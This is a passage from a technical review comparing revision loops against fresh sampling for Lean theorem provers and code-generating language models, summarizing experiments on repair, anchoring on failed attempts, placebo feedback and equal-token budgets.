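A loop can use Lean's errors at two levels. In a step-level prover, the model proposes one tactic at a time and Lean runs it immediately, so a repair changes only the rejected tactic and keeps everything before it. In a whole-proof prover, the model writes the complete proof before Lean checks it. The model then revises using the failed proof and its errors, and may patch a line or change the entire argument. Step-level repair needs less text, but it cannot fix a proof that went wrong many steps earlier.

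### Repairing single steps

*Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) builds repair into a step-level search. The search keeps a queue of unfinished proofs and works on the most promising one. A small model called ReProver proposes K tactics for it, and Lean runs each. When Lean rejects a tactic, a second model receives the current goal, the tactic and the error message, and writes a corrected tactic. It can do this up to R times before the search drops that tactic. With R = 0, this is an ordinary search that discards every rejected tactic. The APRIL project trained the second model, which has 4 billion parameters, to correct failed proofs.

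Deng and colleagues tested all combinations of four values of K and four values of R on 1,990 theorems from the LeanDojo benchmark, with a limit of 600 seconds per theorem. The table shows the percentage of theorems proved and the average time per theorem.

| Candidates (K) | No repair | One repair | Three repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% in 30 s | 9.0% in 30 s | 9.4% in 33 s |
| 3 | 20.9% in 55 s | 23.8% in 84 s | 24.3% in 97 s |
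| 5 | 29.9% in 116 s | 33.5% in 192 s | 34.0% in 237 s |
| 8 | 34.8% in 201 s | 38.7% in 367 s | 38.8% in 486 s |

Repair raised the score in every row, by up to 82 theorems. The first repair produced 84% to 96% of the gain from three repairs, so a second or third repair of the same tactic is rarely worthwhile.

Once running time is counted, sampling more candidates without repair proves more theorems in these comparisons than using repair with fewer candidates. Five candidates with one repair prove 33.5% of the theorems in 192 seconds, while eight candidates without repair prove 34.8% in 201 seconds, or about 26 more theorems for 5% more time. With three repairs, the five-candidate search takes longer than the eight-candidate search and still proves fewer theorems. Three candidates with one repair prove 23.8% in 84 seconds. Running half the theorems with three candidates and half with five,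 all without repair, would prove about 25.4% in about 85 seconds on average.

The table therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title. For a fixed number of candidates, repair finds proofs that the search would otherwise miss. But when the prover's time can go to either repair or extra candidates, extra candidates are the better use of it over most of the range that Deng and colleagues tested.

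Repair is better with one candidate, where it adds 38 theorems and lengthens the average search by less than a second. Without repair, a one-candidate search ends at the first rejected tactic, so any second attempt helps. This gain has limited practical use because searching with three candidates proves more than twice as many theorems in under a minute.

With eight candidates, one repair adds 77 theorems but takes 167 more seconds per theorem. No run used more than eight candidates, so the table has no sampling-only run that took as long. Going from three candidates to five added 0.15 percentage points per extra second, and going from five to eight added 0.06, about 60% less. If the gain fell by the same proportion again, further candidates would add about 0.02 points per second, the same as repair. By this rough estimate, repair probably becomes competitive once the gain from sampling has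 fallen that far, but confirming it would take runs with 12 or 16 candidates.

Deng and colleagues try to match running times. They argue that theorems that hit the time limit inflate average times, so they count how many theorems each search proves within a given time. On this measure, one repair helps at nearly every time limit, and with eight candidates its lead over search without repair grows from 0.6 points at 100 seconds to 2.8 at 600. However, they compare searches only at the same K. A search without repair often runs out of tactics to try and stops early, so it cannot use a longer time limit unless it also gets more candidates. With one candidate, for example, 93% of these searches fail, yet they take only 30 seconds on average out of a possible 600.

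The experiment also does not show how much the error message itself contributes. The repair model is much larger than ReProver and might have proposed better tactics without seeing any error. A run in which the repair model wrote tactics from scratch would have separated the two effects.

In the run with eight candidates and one repair, Lean rejected 89,634 tactics, and the repair model turned 6.2% of them into valid steps. The success rate was 14.6% for tactics that made no progress, 5.4% for unknown names and 1.8% for type mismatches, such as a whole number used where a real number is required. Deng and colleagues conclude that local edits help with shallow mistakes, while other mistakes need a different approach to the proof.

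They repeated the test on Lean Workbook, a set of competition problems, with a weaker setup that could not look up relevant theorems. Two repairs raised the share of theorems proved from 21.4% to 42.9% on 98 problems and from 19.1% to 31.5% on another 89, without losing any earlier proof. These gains are much larger, but every run had five candidates, so the test doesn't show how much extra candidates would have added in the same time.

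### Revising whole proofs at a fixed budget

The best direct evidence on depth and breadth in whole-proof generation comes from Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OProver*. They trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to revise their own Lean proofs. In each round, the model sees the theorem, similar proofs from a database, its latest attempt and Lean's error messages. It doesn't see older attempts, so the prompt stays about the same length throughout the run.

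Ma and colleagues fixed a total budget B of attempts and divided it in different ways between R rounds per run and k separate runs, so that R × k = B. A budget of 256, for example, allowed 16 runs of 16 rounds or 32 runs of 8. On four of their five benchmarks, including MiniF2F (244 high-school competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate theorems), using more rounds per run gave better results at any budget of 16 or more, up to the maximum setting of 16 rounds.

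PutnamBench was the exception. On its 672 problems from the Putnam, a hard competition for undergraduates in North America, 8 rounds worked best at every budget from 16 upwards. With 256 attempts, the larger model solved 11.3% of the problems at 8 rounds and 10.7% at 16. That difference is only four problems and would mean little on its own, but 8 rounds worked best for both models.

By the break-even rule from earlier, extending a run from 8 rounds to 16 beats starting a second run of 8 only if rounds 9 to 16 succeed more often, after eight failed rounds, than the new run would. The later rounds evidently met that standard on the four easier benchmarks but not on PutnamBench, probably because more of the failed runs there had settled on an argument that could never work.

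Counting attempts is less misleading here than in most programming studies. The prompt does not grow, a reply can be as long as 32,000 tokens, and first attempts also receive the similar proofs. A revision therefore takes somewhat more compute than a fresh attempt, but the difference is probably small compared with the compute needed for the reply. The result may still not carry over to other models, because these were trained to use Lean's errors. The larger model was trained with at most two rounds of refinement, so its gains at 16 rounds show that the skill extends well past that depth.

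Doubling the budget also helped less as the budget grew. On ProofNet, going from 8 to 16 attempts added 2.1 points, while going from 128 to 256 added 0.9.

Another test in the same paper is weaker evidence for feedback than it looks, because the version with revision also made more attempts. When Ma and colleagues kept only the first attempt of each of 32 runs, the larger model's score fell from 93.3% to 88.4% on MiniF2F and from 11.3% to 7.0% on PutnamBench. They attribute most of the system's gain to feedback because of this drop. But the full version made up to R attempts in every run. Its 11.3% on PutnamBench equals the score for 32 runs of 8 rounds, which is up to 256 attempts, compared with 32 without revision. Some of the gap must come from the extra attempts, and only the fixed-budget curves separate their effect from that of feedback.

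### When to begin refining

In *Prover Agent*, Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked how many fresh attempts to make before the first revision. In their system, one small model writes an informal proof and another turns it into Lean. If all the fresh attempts fail, a script picks the one with the fewest Lean errors, and the model revises it repeatedly.

On MiniF2F, the score from fresh attempts alone stopped improving at about 80 samples. Revising after 50 or 100 fresh attempts raised the score above what more fresh attempts achieved. Revising after only 1 or 10 did worse than fresh attempts alone, even with 100 rounds of revision.

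The quality of the starting draft seems to explain the difference. As the number of fresh attempts grew, the best draft contained fewer errors, and after 50 attempts most problems had a draft with only one or two. Revision can often fix a nearly finished proof. Baba and colleagues acknowledge that error counts are a crude guide, because a single error may hide the hardest step. Their result agrees with Olausson and colleagues' findings on repair trees, where extra starting programs raised the success rate more reliably than extra repairs.

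The gain from revision was modest. With Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, 50 fresh attempts solved 84.4% of the problems and 50 revisions raised this to 85.7%, or about three more problems. With DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the score rose from 79.9% to 82.0%, or about five more. Since scores without revision had already levelled off, a few extra problems may be worth the compute, but the benchmark's 244 problems are too few to measure such a gain precisely.

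### Letting a model build the proof gradually

Larger general-purpose models benefit far more from Lean's feedback. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, started with a bare model and added parts one at a time, testing on 100 PutnamBench problems. Without feedback, the Claude and Gemini models they tried solved only around 5% of the problems, even with 20 attempts at a complete proof per problem, and further attempts barely helped. Returning the latest failed proof and its errors to the model improved results more than any other addition.

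The loop can help build proofs as well as repair finished ones. Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing part of a proof, and the script returns the goal at each gap. The model can therefore write an outline, check that its parts fit together and fill in the gaps over later rounds. A fresh attempt is a weak alternative here because the model can't test anything and must get everything right at once, including the exact names of theorems in a large and frequently changing library.

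Adding memory brought the second-largest gain. With only the latest attempt in the prompt, the model tended to repeat old mistakes. Requena and colleagues tried either keeping the last five attempts or having the model keep short notes on what it had learned. With the notes, the model proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower total cost, and results varied less from run to run. Tools for searching the library and the web helped less.

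They also sorted failed attempts by their first error. The full system had 53% fewer errors from unknown names and 26% fewer syntax errors than the loop with feedback alone, while the number of attempts that ended with unsolved goals hardly changed. The model spent fewer rounds on writing valid Lean and more on the mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro gained much less from the same loop, perhaps because they often tried to import library files that Lean could not find. This was the first error in 56% of Flash's failed attempts and 33% of Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the two Claude models.

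The final agent used Claude Opus 4.5 for up to 50 rounds and solved 54.7% of the 672 PutnamBench problems. It used an average of 1.4 million tokens per problem, about 70% of them input, and cost $12.60 per problem. Requena and colleagues compared the loop with single attempts by number of samples, which leaves out the cost of the input tokens. The settings differ too much to correct for this exactly, but the gap between the loop and single attempts is so wide that longer prompts alone are unlikely to explain it. Raising the reasoning limit in each round from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the score as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost significantly less.

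Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, built a prover around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. They tested two versions of its tool for writing informal proofs on problem B4, with the same number of model calls. The version that revised its proof from feedback led to a complete formal proof in 5 rounds. The version that wrote independent proofs had not succeeded after 10 rounds. Liu and colleagues conclude from this one problem that revision significantly outperforms independent sampling.

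One problem cannot support that conclusion. If both methods had a 10% chance of success in every round, there would still be about a one in seven chance that revision succeeded within 5 rounds and independent sampling failed in all 10. The tool's feedback came from Gemini 3 Pro acting as a judge, and Lean checked only the formal proof that followed. The comparison therefore tests criticism by a language model more than the use of a proof checker.

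### Keeping the parts that Lean has accepted

Unlike most competition programs, a formal proof can be checked in parts. A prover can split a theorem into *lemmas*, smaller statements that together imply it, and Lean can check each one separately. Once Lean accepts a lemma, later rounds can rely on it.

Baba and colleagues calculated how much proving lemmas separately can reduce the number of attempts. Suppose a proof has m parts and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the rest. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability p^m, so the expected number of attempts is 1/p^m. If each part is a separate lemma, the model needs 1/p attempts per lemma on average, or m/p in total. With ten parts and p = 0.5, that is 1,024 attempts at the whole proof compared with 20 attempts at single lemmas. The real reduction is smaller, since the model must first find a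 suitable set of lemmas, and some of its proposals will be false or useless.

Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced formal proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. According to *Aristotle* (2025), the system first writes an informal proof and breaks it into short lemmas. It then translates the lemma statements into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages. A search program tries to prove each lemma and then the theorem.

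If the theorem remains unproved, the system marks each lemma as proved or unproved and returns the list to the model. The model keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones, which go through the same translation and correction before the next search. According to the model's instructions, the strategy may be unworkable and need replacing, or it may be sound but divided into steps that are still too large for the search. The marked list gives little indication of which is the case, so the model has to judge from the pattern of proved and unproved lemmas.

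Each revision starts from results that Lean has already verified, so it is quite different from editing a faulty proof. Harmonic does not report how this revision compares with writing a new list of lemmas at the same cost. Harmonic's largest runs also retrained the model on its own search records between attempts, so they did more than revise with a frozen model.

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, provides the missing kind of comparison. It uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, to write a *blueprint*, a Lean file of definitions and unproved lemmas that lists which lemmas each proof may use. Separate copies of the model then try to prove the lemmas in parallel, with access to Lean and a library search. If any lemma fails, the model rewrites the blueprint and keeps the finished proofs of unchanged lemmas.

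Failed lemmas come with more information than in Aristotle's marked list. When a lemma is false, the prover can prove its negation, and Lean can check that proof. In one Putnam problem from 1971, the blueprint contained a lemma that functions of a certain kind must be power functions such as n². The prover disproved it with the function that is always 0. The next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1, which rules that function out. When a lemma is too hard, the prover explains where it got stuck and proposes smaller lemmas. The prover disproved at least one lemma in 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems.

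The first blueprint alone led to proofs of 200 PutnamBench problems. After 16 rounds of rewriting, the total was 508, or 75.6%. The whole run cost $294.

Chung and colleagues then compared Goedel-Architect with fresh attempts by the same model on 200 of the problems, counting all input and output tokens. Each fresh attempt was an agent that could call Lean and revise as it went, and each problem allowed up to 32 attempts. The fresh agents solved 54.5% of the problems and needed several times as many tokens as Goedel-Architect to reach a comparable score. Goedel-Architect passed 50% at about 7 million tokens per problem and reached 76.0% after its eighth rewrite. The same model without tools solved 6.5% in 32 attempts.

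Goedel-Architect provides the clearest equal-token win for revision in formal proof. It beat a strong baseline, and its lead is too large for the choice of token measure to reverse. The comparison does not show which part of the system caused the gain, because Goedel-Architect splits problems into lemmas, keeps finished proofs, and passes detailed diagnoses to the next round, while the fresh agents do none of these across attempts. A comparison with generating many new blueprints for the same number of tokens would have tested rewriting more directly.

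A small follow-up suggests that the starting plan can matter more than either breadth or depth. Chung and colleagues took nine problems that the system could not solve from the formal statement alone and reran it 4 to 12 times with its usual rewriting. It failed every time. When they supplied an informal proof from the stronger model Gemini 3.1 Pro for the first blueprint, the system solved all nine.

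### How strong provers divide their budget

The strongest systems of 2026 make this choice at several levels at once. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes EasyProver, which proves that computer programs meet their specifications. Each agent can try several tactics in parallel at the same point in a proof, and can hand parts of the proof to sub-agents, which run the same loop and can delegate in turn. Up to 64 sub-agents can work at the same time, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 in one run. Most of that breadth goes into parts of one proof rather than separate attempts at the whole theorem.

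Developers of commercial provers publish less about their methods. On the January 2026 PutnamBench leaderboard, Aleph Prover solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400. Requena and colleagues found no public account of its design, so we can't tell how it divides the money between new attempts and revisions.

Plain restarts remain competitive among smaller whole-proof models. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Pythagoras-Prover* that their 32-billion-parameter model solved 93 PutnamBench problems without correcting failed proofs. They also compare 64 fresh attempts with the self-correcting version of Goedel-Prover-V2, whose running cost they judge to be similar. The two systems use different models with different training, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of revision itself.

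Other systems choose between fresh attempts and revisions as they go. *Compile to Compress* (2026), a paper mainly about training, includes a simple method that picks its next starting point at random from the original theorem and all earlier failed proofs, so both fresh attempts and revisions continue as the budget grows. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that estimates after each failure how likely another attempt is to succeed and what it will cost, then either continues or restarts with a new set of lemmas. On part of PutnamBench, the controller cut the average cost by 28.2% compared with a fixed number of steps, while solving about as many problems.

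## What happens when a model sees its own failed attempt

A revision prompt usually adds four things to the original task: an instruction to try again, a notice that the last attempt failed, the failed attempt itself, and the diagnostic. The equal-compute comparisons in programming and formal proof measured the combined effect of all four. When a revision loop only matches fresh attempts, the diagnostic may still have helped while another part of the prompt hurt.

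The failed attempt itself is the most likely source of harm. A model with a wrong program in its prompt often repeats it or changes only a line or two, a tendency researchers call *anchoring*. Fresh attempts avoid this because their prompts contain no failed program to copy.

Researchers separate the parts by changing one at a time and using a control borrowed from medical trials. This control, *placebo feedback*, has the form of a real diagnostic but not its information. For the `second_largest` function, a placebo might replace the line about [5, 5, 3] with a bare notice that the program is incorrect, or with a failing test from an unrelated problem. If the placebo and the real diagnostic lead to the same number of repairs, the information in the diagnostic made no difference.

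### Four kinds of retry

Verma applied this design to Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 378 short Python tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model wrote one program per task at temperature zero. It then retried each task it failed up to eight times at temperature 0.8, with one of four kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved after the retries.

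| What the retry prompt added to the task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First program only, no retries) | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The failed program and a bare failure notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The failed program and its test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

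Revision with test results raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over a single program, but fresh attempts raised it by 18.3. Fresh attempts also scored higher at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the four methods' scores were too close to separate. Revision with test results scored 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher than revision with the bare notice at the three sizes, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

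Fresh attempts also required the fewest generated tokens at every model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 63,000 tokens with fresh attempts, 129,000 when revising with test results and 345,000 when revising with written diagnoses. These counts exclude the longer revision prompts, so the full gap is larger.

Verma then compared each program with the one before it. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, versus 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Asking for a written diagnosis cut the near-copies by about a third, and that prompt was the best of the three revision prompts at the two larger sizes.

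To check whether the prompt's extra length caused the harm, Verma ran another experiment with two solved examples from other tasks in the prompt. They made no measurable difference, and any effect was probably smaller than 3.5 points either way. This control is imperfect because the examples were correct programs, while the harmful text was an incorrect program.

#### Why the penalty shrinks

Models of different sizes anchored about equally strongly, but anchoring hurt the larger ones less. Verma argues that a better model's failed program is a better starting point, so staying close to it does less damage. Tests on two DeepSeek-Coder models fit the pattern. Across six setups, the loss from seeing the failed program with a bare notice fell from 13.8 points for a model that initially solved 20% of tasks to 1.9 points for one that initially solved 71%.

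Part of this trend arises because stronger models fail fewer tasks, which leaves fewer where a bad retry prompt can hurt them. Dividing each loss by the share of tasks the model failed at first flattens the trend. The loss is then 14% to 18% of the failed tasks for all models with up to 3 billion parameters, 11% for the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder and 7% for the largest Qwen model. It still shrinks, but only for the two largest models, and six setups are too few to say where it would reach zero.

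### When the diagnostic is worth something

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) found a clearer benefit from test results, using even smaller models on harder problems. İşcan preregistered the hypotheses and analysis before generating the data, although the record was internal to the project. Three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters worked on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems for which eight earlier programs had all failed, giving 290 model-problem pairs. Each method had four attempts per pair, and a program counted only if it passed both the public and hidden tests.

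| What the prompt added to the task | Pairs solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 26 |
| The failed program | 8 |
| The failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| The failed program and up to six failing tests | 26 |
| The failing tests without the program | 15 |

The generic advice was a placebo with the same layout and number of bullet points as the failing tests, but it contained no information about the problem. The model did better with the failing tests than with the placebo on 22 pairs and worse on 7, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests). When it saw only its failed program, it did worse than fresh attempts on 25 pairs and better on 7. Adding the failing tests brought it back to the level of fresh attempts, but no higher.

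The tie is slightly worse for revision than it looks, since the revision prompts were more than three times as long. Both numbers were also small. When İşcan repeated the comparison on 60 other pairs, the generic advice did better than the failing tests. In a later experiment on problems where the best program already passed at least a third of the public tests, adding that program or a record of its execution did no better than a placebo.

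İşcan's loop always revised the program that had passed the most public tests so far, and gave the model up to six failing tests. These choices may explain why the content of feedback mattered there and not in Verma's experiment, but no study has tested that. In both, a small model did at least as well by starting again instead of revising, which bears on cost.

### Showing a prover its own rejected proof

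Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran stricter controls in Lean with two frozen models. They used Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, with its reasoning mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in Lean proofs. They tested Qwen on 167 MiniF2F problems that it had solved less than a quarter of the time in early screening, and DeepSeek-Prover on 137 of the same problems.

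For each problem, Li and Li took one failed proof by the model and its Lean error, built different prompts around them, and drew four samples from each prompt. The proof and error stay the same, so any difference in results comes from what the prompt includes. The table counts the problems solved at least once.

| Prompt | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem only | 15 | 29 |
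| Instruction to produce a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| ... with the right error | 41 | 30 |
| ... with a similar error from another problem | 47 | 32 |
| ... with the model's own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| ... with its own failed proof and the right error | 40 | 12 |
| ... with its own failed proof and a similar wrong error | 27 | 12 |
| ... with another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

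The one-sentence instruction alone raised Qwen's score from 15 problems to 45 and lengthened its typical answer from about 800 characters to 3,000. When both revision and fresh attempts got the instruction, revision solved 40 problems and fresh attempts solved 45. A study that gave the instruction only in revision prompts would have found a large gain for revision, 40 problems against 15, but nearly all of that gain would have come from the instruction.

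#### The cost of seeing the failed proof

Adding the model's own failed proof to the instruction and notice lowered the success rate by 9.0 percentage points for Qwen (95% interval 2.4 to 15.6) and 15.3 for DeepSeek-Prover (9.5 to 21.9). Qwen's drop was not quite significant after a strict correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). The failed proof also lowered success when Li and Li removed the instruction from the prompt.

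Replacing the model's own failed proof with a failed proof of another theorem eliminated the drop in success. Success was 14.4 points higher for Qwen (interval 7.8 to 21.6) and 13.9 points higher for DeepSeek-Prover (8.0 to 20.4) than when the prompt showed the model's own proof. The drop therefore came from showing the model its own failed attempt at the same problem, rather than from adding Lean code to the prompt.

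Copying was more common where success was lower. With its own failed proof in the prompt, DeepSeek-Prover reproduced that proof exactly in 60.8% of samples and Qwen in 16.6%. With the other theorem's proof in the prompt, they reproduced their own earlier failure in 1.6% and 0.6%. Lean rejects the same proof every time, so each exact copy wastes an attempt. This is good evidence for anchoring, but it doesn't prove copying caused the whole drop in success, because DeepSeek-Prover's samples that weren't exact copies also succeeded less often than its fresh attempts.

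#### Where the right error helped

Adding the right error beside the failed proof raised Qwen's score from 18 problems to 40, a gain of 13.2 points (7.2 to 19.2). A wrong error of the same type and similar length raised it only to 27. The right error's advantage over the wrong one, 7.8 points (1.8 to 13.8), is significant under a lenient correction for multiple tests but not under a strict one. When the prompt left out the failed proof, the right error did no better than a wrong one for either model; an error message is of little use without the line it refers to.

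Most of Qwen's recovery came from fixing one kind of mistake. Fifty of its 167 failed proofs used Lean 3 syntax, which Lean 4 rejects. In 48 of these, the error message flagged the old keyword `begin` as unknown.

| Qwen's failed proof | Problems | Solved with the proof alone | With the proof and the right error | With the instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 3 syntax | 50 | 8 | 25 | 31 |
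| Other failures | 117 | 10 | 15 | 14 |

On the 50 Lean 3 problems, the right error message added 34 points (interval 20 to 48). On the others it added 4.3 (interval −0.9 to 9.4), so there may have been no benefit. Including the failed proof in the prompt made Qwen use the old Lean 3 syntax more often. The keyword `begin` appeared in 73.5% of samples with the failed proof and 32.5% without it. The error message mostly corrected a problem that the failed proof had made worse. Fresh attempts solved more of the Lean 3 problems than revision did, even though the error message helped most there.

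Li and Li identified this group only after running the experiment, so the split is exploratory. But it fits the earlier evidence that diagnostics helped most when they contained a fact the model could use.

The right error did not help DeepSeek-Prover, which solved 12 problems with it and 14 without it. All 18 unknown names in the errors from its failed proofs were valid in the 2024 version of Lean's library but have since changed. For example, `div_le_iff` is now `div_le_iff₀`. The error may not have helped because it reports that the old name is unknown, and a model trained on the old library may have no way of knowing the new one. A short list of renamed theorems might have helped much more, but the experiment did not test this.

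Thirty problems in both sets had statements that were incompatible with the current Lean library, so every method failed on them. Excluding them makes the measured effects about a fifth larger and changes none of the conclusions.

### Sixty-four attempts in a row

To test whether a loop recovers after more than one revision, Li and Li ran loops of up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model, with ten runs for each type of prompt. The prompt held as many recent failures as would fit in about 24,500 characters, typically the last seven for Qwen and the last 18 for DeepSeek-Prover. For fresh attempts, they drew 640 samples per problem and calculated the chance that 64 would include a success. The table shows the percentage of runs that found a proof.

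| What each new prompt contained | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only (fresh attempts) | 62.8 | 75.3 |
| Earlier failed proofs | 22.7 | 24.5 |
| Earlier failed proofs and their errors | 44.5 | 24.5 |
| Earlier failed proofs and similar wrong errors | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Earlier errors without the proofs | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Similar wrong errors without the proofs | 57.3 | 81.8 |

When Qwen was given its failed proofs and the errors, it did about as well as with fresh attempts for the first four tries and then did worse. When it was given only the failed proofs, 73.9% of its attempts exactly repeated an earlier proof. Adding the right errors lowered this to 65.7%, and giving it only the errors led to no exact repeats.

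When the prompt included the failed proofs, the right errors again helped Qwen, by 23.6 points over similar wrong errors (12.7 to 35.5), but the full loop still ended 18.3 points below fresh attempts. The experiment had only 11 problems, and the interval for that difference runs from −41.8 to 5.3, so it cannot rule out a tie or a small win for revision. DeepSeek-Prover's deficit of 50.7 points (−66.4 to −34.5) is too large to be chance.

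DeepSeek-Prover scored highest, at 81.8%, when it was given the wrong error messages without the proofs. This does not establish that wrong feedback helps, because the 6.5-point lead over fresh attempts has an interval from −3.4 to 18.3, and a stricter test does not confirm the lead over the right error messages either.

#### The same runs at equal token budgets

These comparisons gave both methods the same number of attempts, which favours revision because its inputs are much longer. A Qwen revision with proofs and errors used about 9,100 input tokens on average, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. Li and Li therefore also compared the methods at equal token budgets, with both stopping at the first accepted proof.

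| Budget per run | Revision minus fresh attempts, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 200,000 tokens in total | −25.9 | −50.4 to −2.4 |
| Qwen, 20,000 output tokens | −0.4 | −19.2 to 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, 200,000 tokens in total | −73.5 | −89.8 to −53.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, 5,000 output tokens | −28.2 | −43.0 to −15.2 |

A second statistical test on Qwen's 25.9-point deficit gave p = 0.066, so that result is borderline. Revision did not do better under either way of counting tokens. The real cost lies between the two counts, because providers charge less for input than for output. Caching would reduce the cost less than usual, because each round drops the oldest attempts once the prompt is full.

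Prompt length alone doesn't explain the gap. Qwen's loop that kept errors but not proofs also used long prompts, yet it stayed within 9 points of fresh attempts at totals between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. Over the same range, the loop that kept the proofs trailed fresh attempts by 12 to 26 points.

Li and Li conclude that a revision loop should discard the failed proof, and that there is no clear evidence for keeping the error message after that. Their advice applies best to models like the two they tested, working on whole proofs short enough to rewrite from scratch. It would be poor advice for a system that keeps lemmas Lean has already accepted.

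### Three explanations tested on reasoning models

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* found that fresh attempts beat revision on LiveCodeBench and examined three possible reasons. It used Qwen3 models, smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5. Reasoning models like these might be expected to escape anchoring, since they can reconsider the problem before answering.

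Fresh attempts might do better than a chain of revisions because a program picks the best of several fresh answers, while the chain submits its last one. Applying the same selection to the chain narrowed the gap but did not close it. Selection helped partly because some chains had replaced a correct program with a wrong one. When the selection also used the hidden tests, which makes it nearly perfect, the gap grew.

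Prompt length does not seem to explain the gap. With up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code files in front of each problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of problems with a single answer, compared with 62.2% without the files. With the best of eight answers, it solved 77.8% in both cases. A gap also remained when the prompt kept only the latest solution in the chain, which adds little length.

The researchers favour the remaining explanation, lost exploration. Solutions in a chain resembled one another more than fresh attempts did. On one similarity measure with a maximum of 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 for fresh attempts and 0.97 for a chain that kept every earlier solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rose from 0.84 to 0.90. The models also reasoned less when the prompt included earlier solutions. With a full history, Flash's reasoning fell below 2,000 tokens on average, even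 though its length was not limited. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, after getting the same error from the same test.

In a related experiment with Flash, including earlier solutions in the prompt improved the result of a single further attempt, but starting from the problem alone worked better when taking the best of several. Earlier solutions can therefore improve the average answer while making the answers so alike that extra samples add little.

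The researchers also looked inside Qwen3-14B and found that *induction heads*, components that locate an earlier stretch of similar text and copy what came after it, were active whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. This suggests how copying happens, but it doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy copying causes.

The usual revision chain received errors only from the public tests, so it stopped as soon as a program passed them, even if the program was wrong. In a final experiment, the researchers also gave the model errors from the hidden tests. Revision then caught up with fresh attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. On hard problems, fresh attempts were still level or ahead. No real system would have the hidden tests, so these results are close to the best that feedback could do for these models.

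### Why deleting the failure is not always enough

If the failed attempt does the harm, the obvious remedy is to delete it and try again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives a mathematical argument for this. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and every later attempt in the same conversation succeeds with a lower probability p₁, because the earlier failures have contaminated the prompt. The chance of success within K attempts is then

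p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K − 1)]

Clearing the prompt restores the first-attempt success rate, p₀, for every attempt, so under these assumptions clearing always helps. Yang fits the formula to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every bug, three would have solved 98.6%. The fit gives a success rate of p₁ = 11.3% for each retry with a failed attempt in the prompt.

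That number does not show that contamination caused the shortfall. Yang fits a formula with two free values to two results, so it is bound to match. The bugs left after a failed first attempt are also harder than average, which lowers later success rates even with a clean prompt. Yang's data include an agent that solved 49.5% of its tasks with five fresh attempts, where the same calculation predicts 86.7%, even though earlier failures could not have contaminated those attempts. Retrying the same failed bugs with and without the earlier failure in the prompt would test whether contamination lowers success rates.

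Seeing its own failed attempt can make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this in small agents that call tools, such as a function that looks up a contact. Six models with 0.14 to 1.7 billion parameters chose among four possible calls. On average, the probability of the failing call rose from 0.06 before the model tried it to 0.54 once the failed call and its error were in the prompt. About 83% of this effect came from the presence of the call's text, and rewording the error hardly changed the effect.

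Gumaan then let the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 work through 24 tasks at temperature zero, with different ways of recording a failure.

| What happened after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error stayed in the prompt | 31 | 42 |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24 | 58 |
| The program deleted the failed step | 80 | 33 |
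| A short description replaced the failed call | 16 | 33 |
| The program blocked the exact call from being written again | 8 | 42 |

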